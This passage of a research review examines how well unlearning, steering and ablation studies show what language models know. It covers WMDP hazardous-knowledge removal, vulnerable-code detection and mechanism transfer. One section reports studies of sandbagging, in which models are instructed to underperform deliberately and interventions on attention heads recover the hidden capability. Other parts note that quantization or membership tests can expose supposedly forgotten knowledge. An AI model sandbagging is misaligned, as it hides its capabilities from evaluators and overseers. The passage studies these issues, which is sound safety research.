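The boundary was also less precise than the MMLU average suggests. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell greatly in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Because the average covers 57 subjects, a 25-point fall in one of them would lower it by less than half a point if all subjects counted equally.

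After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr and Yi scored about as badly on the 122 withheld biology questions as on those in the public benchmark, so CUT had disrupted more than the answers to the published questions.

### Steering behind a gate

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes a method, GUARD-IT, that leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs. Beforehand, it sorts documents on the unwanted topic into clusters and averages the model's activations over each cluster. When a question arrives, a separate small text encoder compares it with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the gate stays shut and the model runs unmodified. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the vectors of the matching clusters to get $p$ and removes the part that $p$ shares with $r$, the average activation on text the model should retain:

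$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

It rescales $v$ to a typical activation length, giving $\hat v$, then subtracts some of it from the residual stream $h$ at one layer and restores the original length:

$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha \hat v\|}$$

For example, take $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and suppose the first coordinate represents the topic, so $\hat v = (5, 0)$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the subtraction gives $(1, 4)$, and rescaling to length 5 gives about $(1.2, 4.9)$. The topic coordinate has shrunk by more than half, but the vector's length is unchanged, which should disturb later layers less.

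On Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. This removed about 92% of the cybersecurity score above chance, compared with 2.5% of the MMLU score above chance. RMU's published scores were 28.20% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.50% on MMLU. With 1,987 cybersecurity questions, sampling error is about one percentage point, so GUARD-IT's score on them is hard to distinguish from guessing, and its lead over RMU there could be due to chance.

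The researchers first tested GUARD-IT on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget made-up authors whose biographies it memorized during fine-tuning. The method worked there and on WMDP, which they regard as a test of capability. They infer that the result "points to a shared mechanism between memorization removal and capability control".

An ablation that lowers scores on both WMDP and TOFU is weak evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for both, because the ablation could remove something both tasks need even if they otherwise work differently. If WMDP demands more reasoning than TOFU, as the researchers believe, the two benchmarks depend on somewhat different processing.

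The MMLU result is weaker evidence of separability than it looks, because the gate applies the steering only to selected questions. Most MMLU questions are unrelated to cybersecurity, so Zephyr presumably answered them without steering. Scores on those questions would then have held up even if the steering destroyed every ability the model has. For the same reason, MMLU cannot rule out a breakdown in letter selection here, though it partly could for CUT.

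An ungated comparison would have helped, but the paper reports one only for TOFU. Without the gate and the clusters, steering lowered a measure of general usefulness from 0.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.67 to 0.52 in Llama 3.2 3B, so the selectivity in those models came largely from the gate. On TOFU, a gate that matched words did as well as one that used the text encoder. The experiment on Zephyr therefore shows that software outside the model can recognize cybersecurity questions and that steering can ruin the answers to them, but it provides little evidence about whether Zephyr itself stores that knowledge separately from its other knowledge.

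### Confined to a topic or limited to lookup

Even a score drop confined to the targeted topic would not show whether the original score reflected retrieval or general competence. Removing a topic from a model, like filtering it out of the training data, stops the model from computing answers about that topic as well as recalling them.

The invented table below shows the results expected from two ideal interventions. One removes all knowledge of boiling, and the other removes the ability to look up any stored fact.

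| Question | Boiling removed | Lookup removed |
|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | Fails | Fails |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Succeeds | Fails |
| The prompt gives the sea-level figure and the rate. What is the boiling point at 2,100 metres? | Probably fails | Succeeds |

Comparing WMDP with MMLU covers only the first two rows of the table. The observed pattern matches the middle column, which supports the claim that the intervention was confined to a topic. To show that the model's answers came from lookup alone, a researcher would need a test like the one in the third row, which supplies the facts and leaves the reasoning to the model.

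Nearly half of the cybersecurity questions in the 4,157-question version of WMDP require reading code or network data in the prompt. Zephyr scored 24.9% on the full cybersecurity set after CUT. It would have scored about 34% if CUT had removed only stored facts and Zephyr had kept an accuracy of 42.9% on the code and network data questions while guessing on the rest.

CUT therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to work with supplied material too. Zephyr may instead have already been close to guessing on the code questions, leaving little to damage. Separate scores for the two kinds of question, before and after unlearning, would show which explanation is right, as would open-book biology questions like those O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models.

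### Suppressed or removed

A model can fail a question because it has lost the fact or because it can't retrieve it. The GUARD-IT researchers state that the content stays in the weights, and switching off the steering restores the original model.

CUT and RMU do change the weights, which makes the question harder. Li and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers meant to predict the right option from the model's activations. They trained the probes on half of WMDP's questions and tested them on the other half. After CUT, probes at every layer did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that CUT does more than superficially hide the knowledge.

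The probes show that the answer is missing from the activations, but it could still be in the weights. CUT updates one layer and the two before it. If those layers scramble the subject of the question, the MLPs in later layers never receive the pattern that would trigger the lookup. A probe would then find nothing, even if those MLPs still stored the fact.

Some of the scores are also too low to be explained by ignorance alone. Zephyr scored 29.3% in biology after CUT, while the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without the relevant documents scored about 40%. Always choosing the longest option would score 46% on the public questions, and a model that had lost only its knowledge of biology should still be able to use such cues. The comparison is rough because the models and question sets differ, but it suggests that CUT disrupts how the model handles the whole question.

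The unlearned models' output supports this. Li and colleagues used an automated attack, which searches for text that will make a model answer, on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The original Yi-34B gave the answers within 50 steps, but after unlearning with CUT it was still producing gibberish at 2,500 steps. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would more likely have written something fluent but wrong.

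GUARD-IT usually left the TOFU models fluent. When asked about an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer, a steered Llama 3.2 3B gave the father's job as chef and the mother's as florist. But Llama 3.1 8B, steered the same way, still gave the right answer.

Steering also left a statistical trace. Several standard tests estimate whether a model was trained on a text from how well it predicts that text. Before steering, these tests ranked a forgotten passage as more familiar than an unseen one almost every time. If the model had seen neither passage, they would do so half the time. After steering, four of the five tests did so only about a quarter of the time, so the forgotten text usually looked less familiar than new text. An attacker who knew about the steering could reverse the test's ranking to identify the forgotten text.

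Another check is to round a model's weights to lower precision. If a forgotten answer comes back, the weights must have retained it, because rounding adds no knowledge. The GUARD-IT paper cites earlier studies in which this happened, but its own results are mixed. On one set of TOFU authors, the forgetting score of the UNDIAL method fell from 0.60 to 0.40 when the researchers rounded Llama 3.1 8B to four bits, which suggests recovery. The score rose in the two smaller Llama models.

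### Low scores that hide knowledge

A low score can also be deliberate. Researchers call this sandbagging, and they usually study it by telling a model to answer incorrectly. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They compared the activity of attention heads under honest and sandbagging instructions, and picked out the heads whose connections with related heads weakened most.

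On MMLU, zeroing the outputs of these heads raised the lowered scores more than zeroing random heads did on average, even when the random heads came from the same layers. Under honest instructions, the same ablation reduced scores by at most 1.25 points. On WMDP, they combined the ablation with other techniques, such as putting five worked examples in the prompt, and also tried training a small adjustment to the selected heads instead of removing them. The table gives WMDP accuracy in per cent.

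| Model | Told to underperform | With examples | Examples, heads removed | Heads adjusted by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.75 | 19.92 | 22.58 | 60.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.25 | 63.83 | 68.33 | 63.60 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.75 | 48.33 | 50.50 | 57.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.50 | 22.42 | 39.00 | 62.90 |

Training a small adjustment to some of Mistral's heads raised its WMDP score from 24.75%, about what guessing would produce, to 60.70%. The training examples came from MMLU, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model what WMDP tests. Removing heads was much less effective for Mistral, which stayed below its starting score when the prompt included examples.

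Llama's score is revealing even without an intervention, because 14.5% is well below chance. Suppose a model knows a fraction $K$ of the answers, avoids the right option on those questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$p = \frac{1-K}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = 1 - 4p$$

For Llama, $K$ is 0.42, so answering honestly would give it a score of 0.42 + 0.58/4, or about 56%. The trained adjustment reached 62.9%, reasonably close to this. The estimate would be too high if Llama sometimes refused or gave no valid letter, since those answers also count as wrong.

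When removing attention heads raises a score, the knowledge is still available without those heads, so the increase isn't evidence that they stored it. They may help carry out the instruction to underperform. Niyigaba and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between the changes in connectivity and sandbagging. The recovered score also doesn't show whether the model recalled its answers or reasoned its way to them.

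## Causal studies of cybersecurity tasks

Some cybersecurity tests have a model do part of the actual work, such as judging whether code contains a security flaw or finding an address in a network record. Two studies from 2026 ran ablation experiments on these two tasks using small open models. The address task requires only copying from the prompt, so it shows what ablation results look like when a model is certainly retrieving.

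### Datasets of vulnerable code

To test whether a model can detect vulnerabilities, researchers usually show it a single function, a self-contained block of a program, and ask whether the function has a flaw. They collect examples from past security fixes. BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels a function as vulnerable if a fix later changed it. But programmers often adjust other functions while repairing the faulty one, so many labels are wrong.

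Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, cite a manual check in which only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels in the BigVul dataset were correct. They also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its test set had exact copies in the training set. They built PrimeVul to avoid both problems. It labels a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed nothing else, or if the public description of the flaw points to that function. In manual checks, labels from these two rules were correct 86% and 92% of the time, respectively. PrimeVul also removes duplicates and reserves the newest code for testing, so models don't train on fixes made after those in the test set.

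Scores on the new dataset were much lower. The measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall $R$ (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

After training on BigVul, StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.26% on BigVul but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score to 18.05%. The datasets differ in labels, duplicates, age of code and share of vulnerable functions, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences inflated the BigVul score. Still, a model that had learned to recognize flaws in general should have scored higher than 3.09% on PrimeVul.

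Vocabulary is one possible shortcut. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published method. It reached only 11% on DiverseVul, so word counts are not equally predictive in every dataset.

Risse and colleagues also examined 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in three popular datasets. They judged that 151 were actually vulnerable, and that none of these could be recognized as such without information from outside the function. For example, a function that divides by one of its inputs will crash if the input is zero, but the flaw matters only if another part of the program can pass it zero. PrimeVul draws on two of the same datasets, so many of its functions probably have this problem too. A correct answer about an isolated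 function may therefore be only an informed guess.

### Removing layers and neurons from Gemma

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, judges whether code is vulnerable. They used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and did not train the model further. Activity in the model peaked around layers 6–7 and 10–11, so they mean-ablated each of those four layers in turn.

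They also looked for individual neurons in layer 7 that respond more to vulnerable code, scoring each neuron $n$ by the difference in its average activation $a_n$:

$$S_n = \frac{1}{|X_V|}\sum_{x \in X_V} a_n(x) - \frac{1}{|X_S|}\sum_{x \in X_S} a_n(x)$$

$X_V$ is the set of vulnerable functions and $X_S$ is the set of safe ones. One experiment set the 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero, and a separate experiment zeroed a single attention head, head 2 in layer 0.

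Al Atiiq and colleagues report that ablating layer 11 cut the detection of vulnerable code from 100% to 6.0%, and zeroing the 20 neurons cut it to 50.6%. They conclude that the model detects vulnerabilities with a small, identifiable set of components.

The baseline is 100% because the ablation tests included only functions that the intact model had classified correctly. The published percentages fit a sample of 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If the intact model got only those functions right, it recognized 35% of the vulnerable code and labeled 94% of the safe code correctly, so it was already much more inclined to answer "safe".

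Selecting only correct answers also exaggerates the effect of any disturbance. If a model answered by tossing a coin, its accuracy on the functions it got right would be 100% by construction, and would fall to about 50% if it tossed again, even though it had no skill to lose. Gemma's answers were not this random, but its starting accuracy of 100% also results from the selection.

### A shift towards answering "safe"

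We can learn more by also counting the false alarms. We calculated the last column of this table from the published percentages, assuming that every answer was either "vulnerable" or "safe".

| Ablated | Vulnerable code called vulnerable | Safe code called vulnerable | "Vulnerable" answers out of 305 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 83 |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 5.4% | 35 |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 36.9% | 98 |
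| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 3.1% | 23 |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 35.1% | 83 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 5.9% | 55 |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 4.9% | 62 |

Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of "vulnerable" by the same amount for every function. The model would then miss the vulnerable functions it had only narrowly flagged, and its answers on safe code would stay correct. Detection would drop sharply even though the model could distinguish the two kinds of code as well as before. A shift like this could explain most of the damage from ablating layers 6 and 10, the 20 neurons and the attention head, because in all four cases the model gave far fewer "vulnerable" answers and raised few false alarms.

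With layer 11 ablated, the model gave exactly as many "vulnerable" answers as before, but 78 of the 83 were now about safe code. It flagged safe functions at almost six times the rate of vulnerable ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the ablation as "effectively blinding the model to vulnerabilities", but a blinded model would flag both kinds of code at about the same rate, and this one still distinguished them to some extent, with the labels reversed. Ablating layer 7 had a similar effect. The cause is unclear, though neighbouring layers in Gemma models often cancel part of each other's output, so removing one could reverse the balance.

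The study has no matched controls. Al Atiiq and colleagues did not ablate 20 random neurons, a random head or any layer outside the four they had picked, and they did not test the ablated model on another task. They also tested the ablations on functions from the same 472 they had used to choose the components. The results show that these interventions change Gemma's answers, but not that the components are specific to vulnerability detection or that the answers rest on an understanding of the code.

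### Testing a function against its own repair

Testing a model on paired functions can separate detection from a preference for one answer. The model sees a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after the fix, and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and not the repaired one. A model that flags every function with probability $p$, whatever the code, has a probability $p(1-p)$ of getting a pair right and the same probability of getting it backwards by flagging only the repaired version. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones therefore gives any such model an expected net score of zero.

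Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, applied this test to 68 models. The net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of them. On PrimeVul's pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 8% and Grok 4.3 18%. The models usually gave the same answer to both versions in a pair. Across seven models and six benchmarks, F1 correlated at 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but at only 0.16 with how often it got the pair right. Some of the pairs may be impossible to judge without the rest of the program, so these low scores don't show that the models can't find flaws.

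Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested "abliterated" versions of eight models, which lack the internal direction associated with refusing requests. In seven of the eight, the net score stayed within 0.035 of the original, but the preferred answer often changed. The original Qwen3-4B flagged both functions in 26% of pairs and passed both in 47%, while the abliterated version flagged both in 7% and passed both in 74%. A researcher who counted only the vulnerable functions that the model flagged could have concluded that the refusal direction detects vulnerabilities.

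Repeating the Gemma ablations on pairs of flawed and repaired code would help if the intact model can distinguish the two versions, but that is doubtful. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested whether Gemma 2 9B, a larger Gemma model, favoured "vulnerable" more for the flawed version than for the repaired one, and it did little better than chance.

The models' activations contain more information than their answers. Linear probes ranked the two versions correctly in a median of 78% of pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%. On pairs where the fix had removed code, the median was only 55%, so the probes seem to respond to code that fixes typically add. Nobody intervened to test whether the models use this signal.

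### Heads that respond to safe code

Al Atiiq and colleagues have a theory about how Gemma reaches its verdict. They think certain attention heads recognize signs of careful programming, such as a check that an index is within bounds, and that the model answers "vulnerable" when these heads find nothing. They ranked heads by the magnitude of

$$I_h = (\bar m_V - \bar m_S) + 0.5\,(\bar H_S - \bar H_V)$$

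where $\bar m$ is the head's average largest attention weight, $\bar H$ is the average entropy of its attention (higher when attention is more spread out), and the subscripts stand for vulnerable and safe code. A negative score means that the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The top five heads all had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49.

The length of the functions could produce such scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens has a largest weight of $1/n$ and an entropy of $\log n$. If the vulnerable functions were 400 tokens long and the safe ones 100, this head would score

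$$(0.0025 - 0.01) + 0.5\,(4.61 - 5.99) \approx -0.70$$

without recognizing anything. Vulnerable functions about 2.6 times as long as the safe ones would be enough for a score of −0.49. The study does not describe matching the functions for length, and one of its other measurements suggests that the lengths differed. It reports averages of 25,000 to 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable code and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe code. These counts far exceed the 2,304 numbers in the model's residual stream at one position, so they are presumably totals over all tokens, which would be larger for longer functions. A plot of the top-ranked head does show sharp peaks of attention in safe code, so length may not be the whole explanation.

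The ablation evidence doesn't support the theory either. Of the five heads, Al Atiiq and colleagues ablated only head 2 in layer 0. If that head signals safety, removing it should make the model flag more code as vulnerable, but the model flagged fewer functions, 62 instead of 83. The two heads most central to the theory, in layers 5 and 7, still need to be tested the same way.

The theory can also be tested without ablation. Al Atiiq and colleagues point out that if the model relies on detecting familiar safeguards, an attacker could hide a flaw by adding irrelevant checks. Researchers could add such checks to the vulnerable functions and see whether Gemma's verdict changes. If it did, Gemma would be responding to the appearance of safe code without determining whether the checks protect anything.

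### Reading an address from a record

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies a task designed to test retrieval. Each prompt contains a short record with a website's domain name and its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. The model has to give one or the other. The answer is always in the prompt, so the model does not need to know anything about the real website.

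The researchers first zeroed one head at a time in five Qwen and Gemma models and measured how much the log-probability of the answer's first token fell. They then patched the 50 most important heads between the retrieval prompt $x$ and a control prompt $x'$, which has the same record but asks for the website's category. For a head with output $a$ and the correct address $y$,

$$N = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x;\ a \leftarrow a(x'))$$

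$$S = \log p(y \mid x';\ a \leftarrow a(x)) - \log p(y \mid x')$$

$N$ is a noising test of necessity. $S$ is a denoising test of sufficiency, using a question that doesn't ask for the address.

To check selectivity, they compared each head's ablation effect on retrieval with its average effect on three other questions: the website's category, what "IP" stands for, and a simple sum. They kept up to 20 heads with positive selectivity and the highest $N + S$, then dropped those whose activity also looked like retrieval when the question was only about vocabulary. This left one to nine heads per model, out of 128 to 1,152 candidates. The table shows the effect, in nats, of patching these heads together, with a random set of the same size as a control.

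| Model | Heads | Necessity | Sufficiency | Sufficiency, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | 0.103 | 9.35 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 0.020 | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0.000 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | 0.000 | 3.33 | −0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | 0.000 | 0.18 | −0.17 |

In Qwen3.5-4B, inserting the outputs of nine heads made the address more than 10,000 times as likely. In the smaller Gemma model, the increase was about 20%. The chosen heads had a larger effect than the random ones in all five models. This is good evidence that the chosen heads contribute to retrieval, though the results come from a single run per model.

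Necessity was close to zero in three of the models. Kadir and colleagues attribute this partly to log-probabilities that were already near zero before patching, which they say left little room for a drop. A log-probability near zero has plenty of room to fall, but it is a poor measure of small changes when the model is almost certain. At a starting value of −0.0001, dividing the odds in favour of the answer by $e$ would lower it by less than 0.0002. A logit difference would show this change more clearly.

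Even so, these models gave the address a probability near 1 without the chosen heads' retrieval output, so other heads can probably supply it. A separate search that removed heads in growing groups supports this, finding sets whose removal did as much damage but that shared only three to five heads with the original list of 20. Removing the heads that copy may therefore barely affect the answer, even when the model is certainly copying.

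The sufficiency test does not show what information the heads carry. The control prompt contains the same record, so the patched output could carry either the address itself or only a signal that causes later layers to read the address field. Putting a different record in the control prompt would distinguish these possibilities. If the model still produced the original address, the heads must have carried it.

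These heads do not seem to be specific to network addresses. When Kadir and colleagues added another field to the records, either a hardware identifier or the number of seconds a record stays valid, the same heads also helped retrieve it. In every model, they again did better than random heads in the sufficiency test.

The study's most prominent figure, 99.5–100%, is the accuracy of a separate classifier that uses the heads' activity to predict whether the model is retrieving network information. It does not measure how well the models retrieved addresses or how they performed without the heads. In both Gemma models, the classifier also responded to a retrieval question with no record to read, and in four of the five models it responded to a request for a flight's gate number.

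### From one function to a whole attack

An attacker looking for an unknown flaw must decide which part of a system to examine, gather the surrounding code, form a hypothesis and test it. Gemma, by contrast, received a single function and gave a one-word verdict. The address task supplied both the record and the exact question to answer about it.

Risse and colleagues suggest a stricter test of vulnerability detection, in which the model has to produce a test case that triggers the flaw. A model could not pass just by relying on word counts or favoring one answer. It could still reproduce a memorized exploit, so the test would have to use flaws that were unknown when the model was trained.

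However, reading addresses is part of a real attack, so ablation over a whole run is hard to interpret. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, and each step requires the model to copy something correctly. If the model succeeds 99% of the time at each step and cannot retry, it completes about 72% of runs. An ablation that lowers the success rate per step to 95% would cut completed runs to about 19%, even if the model planned the attack as well as before.

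Testing single decisions would be more informative. The researcher could give the intact and ablated models the same record of an attack in progress and measure the probability each assigns to a sensible next action, such as examining a particular machine. In a matched prompt, the next action would be to copy an address from the record. If an ablation impaired only the choice of machine, a failure to copy could not explain the impairment.

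## Whether an identified mechanism carries over to new prompts

Suppose a researcher has found a few components that a model needs to answer that water boils at 90 °C in a hut at 3,000 metres. This finding is evidence about general competence only if the model also needs those components when the hut is at 2,100 metres or the question is worded differently. Ablating them on the original question cannot show this, because the model may have stored the answer to that question.

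Researchers have tested this in two ways. They can move a component's output into a different prompt and see whether the computation transfers too, or they can use what they learned on one set of prompts to predict the model's behaviour on another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for prediction because, when two explanations of a model are both reproducible, only their different predictions for unfamiliar inputs can decide which one justifies an intervention.

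### Four tests for one attention head

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran four tests on attention heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The harmless prompts came in five families of 25 prompts each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. A set of factual questions served as a control.

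The test of necessity is a zero ablation of the head at every token. If $\Delta_f(h)$ is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the correct answers in family $f$, the head's score is

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

This score is stricter than one that subtracts the average damage to other tasks, because serious damage to any one of them lowers it. Quirke built a set of five heads for each of the 18 combinations of model and family, including the factual control. In 13 combinations, removing the set damaged the target family clearly more than the others. Two showed broader damage, and three failed the test.

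The decodability test checks whether a simple classifier can read information about the task from the heads' outputs. From the combined outputs of five heads, classifiers identified the prompt family with 76–93% accuracy. From the output of one Llama head, a classifier also identified which property of a number the question was about, with 92% accuracy. This test is purely descriptive, because a model may never use the information that a classifier can read.

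For same-prompt repair, Quirke ablated a head everywhere and then restored its normal output, either at the tokens of the prompt or at those of the answer. If the ablation costs $D$ nats and $D'$ of that remains after the restoration, the repaired share is

$$\text{repair} = \frac{D - D'}{D}$$

A large repair from the prompt's tokens means that the model needs the head while reading the question.

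The test of cross-prompt transfer patches activations from one prompt into another that asks for a different computation. For example, the source might be "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" and the target "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" If a head's output carries the instruction to add, patching it into the target should push the model's answer from 3:00 towards 7:00. Quirke counts a transfer only if the model's preferred answer changes and the effect is larger than that of matched controls.

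### Time arithmetic in Qwen

Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Removing the five selected heads cost 1.875 nats, which makes the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely, while the worst damage to any other family was 0.486 nats. For the leading head, head 0 in layer 0, restoring the output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, against 6% at the answer's tokens. (For all five heads together, the prompt's tokens accounted for 72%.)

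Quirke then moved the leading head's output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts. This raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, which more than tripled the answer's probability. Without a control, the increase would look like a successful transfer of addition.

In the control, the source and target prompts required the same computation and differed only in context or wording, so there was no new operation to transfer. The source answer's log-probability still rose by 1.338 nats, slightly more than in the main experiment. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head's output seems to carry general information about the source prompt rather than the operation it requires.

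The same pattern of good repair and failed transfer appeared in all eight heads and head sets that Quirke lists as mainly needed during reading.

| Model and family | Heads | Damage repaired from the prompt's tokens | Effect on the source answer, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
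| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Five heads | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 95% | Controls moved comparably |
| Mistral, comparison | Five heads | 83% | Controls moved comparably |

(A repair above 100% means that the restored model did slightly better than the intact one.)

Other heads matter only while the model is answering. For head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen, which dominated the arithmetic set, restoring its output at the answer's tokens repaired all the damage from ablation, while restoring it at the prompt's tokens repaired 2%. This head looked specific to arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probabilities, but not when Quirke counted wrong answers. By that count, ablating it caused errors on about 9% of the arithmetic prompts and 10% of a control set made up mostly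 of clock-time questions.

### How much a failed transfer can show

Quirke ran the full transfer test, with matched controls, in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, though these include every model and every family. The earlier transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The prompts followed fixed templates, and the main tests covered attention heads but not MLPs.

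A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a computation that does transfer. To check this, Quirke took a function vector, an internal state that represents a task inferred from examples, and inserted it into a Qwen prompt that left the task unspecified. Success on a comparison task rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite comparison. The transfer tests on attention heads are like this harder case, because a subtraction prompt already specifies subtraction.

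Quirke also trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract modulo 10, keeping only the last digit. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact internal state for the operation. Inserting the opposite state made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs formed no such strong state, so they provided no test of the method. Neither this experiment nor the function vector shows that the method would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a full-sized model under a competing instruction, so Quirke doesn't claim that no such state exists.

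An experiment on longer arithmetic expressions had a similar outcome. Quirke found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separated addition from subtraction inside expressions such as $(a \pm b) \times c$, and added it while the model was answering. The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials when switching from addition to subtraction, and in 0 of 32 for the reverse. The results were the same for $(a \pm b) + c$. With 32 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%. For one of the two switches in the multiplication version, the insertion barely changed Qwen's output, so that failure is weaker evidence. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed before the insertion step.

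These failures also provide little evidence about whether the models can do arithmetic on new numbers. A head that fetches the first number in a sum may work on every sum the model sees, but moving its output to another prompt would move a number rather than an operation. Conversely, an induction head works on sequences the model has never seen, but it only copies. Transfer is evidence about what a component carries, and a component that transfers perfectly may still perform narrow retrieval.

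### Predicting which answers will be right

Prediction has worked better than transplanting. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a mechanism on familiar prompts and used it to predict whether the model would answer altered prompts correctly. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified.

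Their main method is counterfactual simulation. In the names task, where the model has to find the name that occurs only once, the key variable is whether that name comes first or second. The researchers search for the part of the residual stream that holds this variable, using prompts the model gets right. For a new prompt $x$, they copy that part, $V(x)$, into $k$ prompts $b_i$ that the model is known to answer correctly, and compute

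$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\hat y(b_i;\ V \leftarrow V(x)) = y_i^*\,\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer after the swap, $y_i^*$ is the answer that prompt $b_i$ should produce if the variable has its new value, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If the model chose the second name in the new prompt, each of the other prompts should now produce its own second name. If this works in nine cases out of ten, the new prompt scores 0.9, which suggests the model solved it in the usual way.

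Huang and colleagues tested the scores on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They report the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its answer, at the better of the settings they tried, and with a probe trained on the model's state at the last prompt token.

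| Task and change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names task, with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? New currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Country of a city, with unusual examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, with a misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings. Many internal features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did on altered ones. Those few tended to be the features that affected the model's answers, which supports looking for features with a causal effect. However, some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

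The MMLU result is the most relevant to tests like WMDP and also the weakest in the table. On unaltered MMLU questions, confidence predicted correctness slightly better than simulation did (0.810 against 0.785). MMLU's subjects have little in common except their format, so the researchers used the position of the chosen option as the variable. A good score therefore indicates that the model chose its option in the usual way, but not whether it recalled the underlying fact or worked it out.

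In the country task, the mechanism carried over to prompts with unusual examples, but it was still a lookup, because naming a city's country is recall. In all these tests, the researchers changed the wording, the names or the examples, but not the method of solution. The results are good evidence that a known mechanism can survive such changes, but they don't show that it can solve a new kind of problem.

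### Two rules that agree on the training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The models all did well on familiar inputs but differed on new ones. In the training data, a string such as "(())" was true and "(()" was false. A model could label these correctly by checking that the brackets were properly nested, or just by checking that there were equal numbers of each kind. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has equal numbers of each kind but is not properly nested, and no string like it appeared in training.

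All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, some counted brackets, some came close to following the nesting rule, and some fell in between. Eighteen others, all with a single layer, judged new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. A shortcut can therefore determine a model's answers to unfamiliar problems without affecting its benchmark score.

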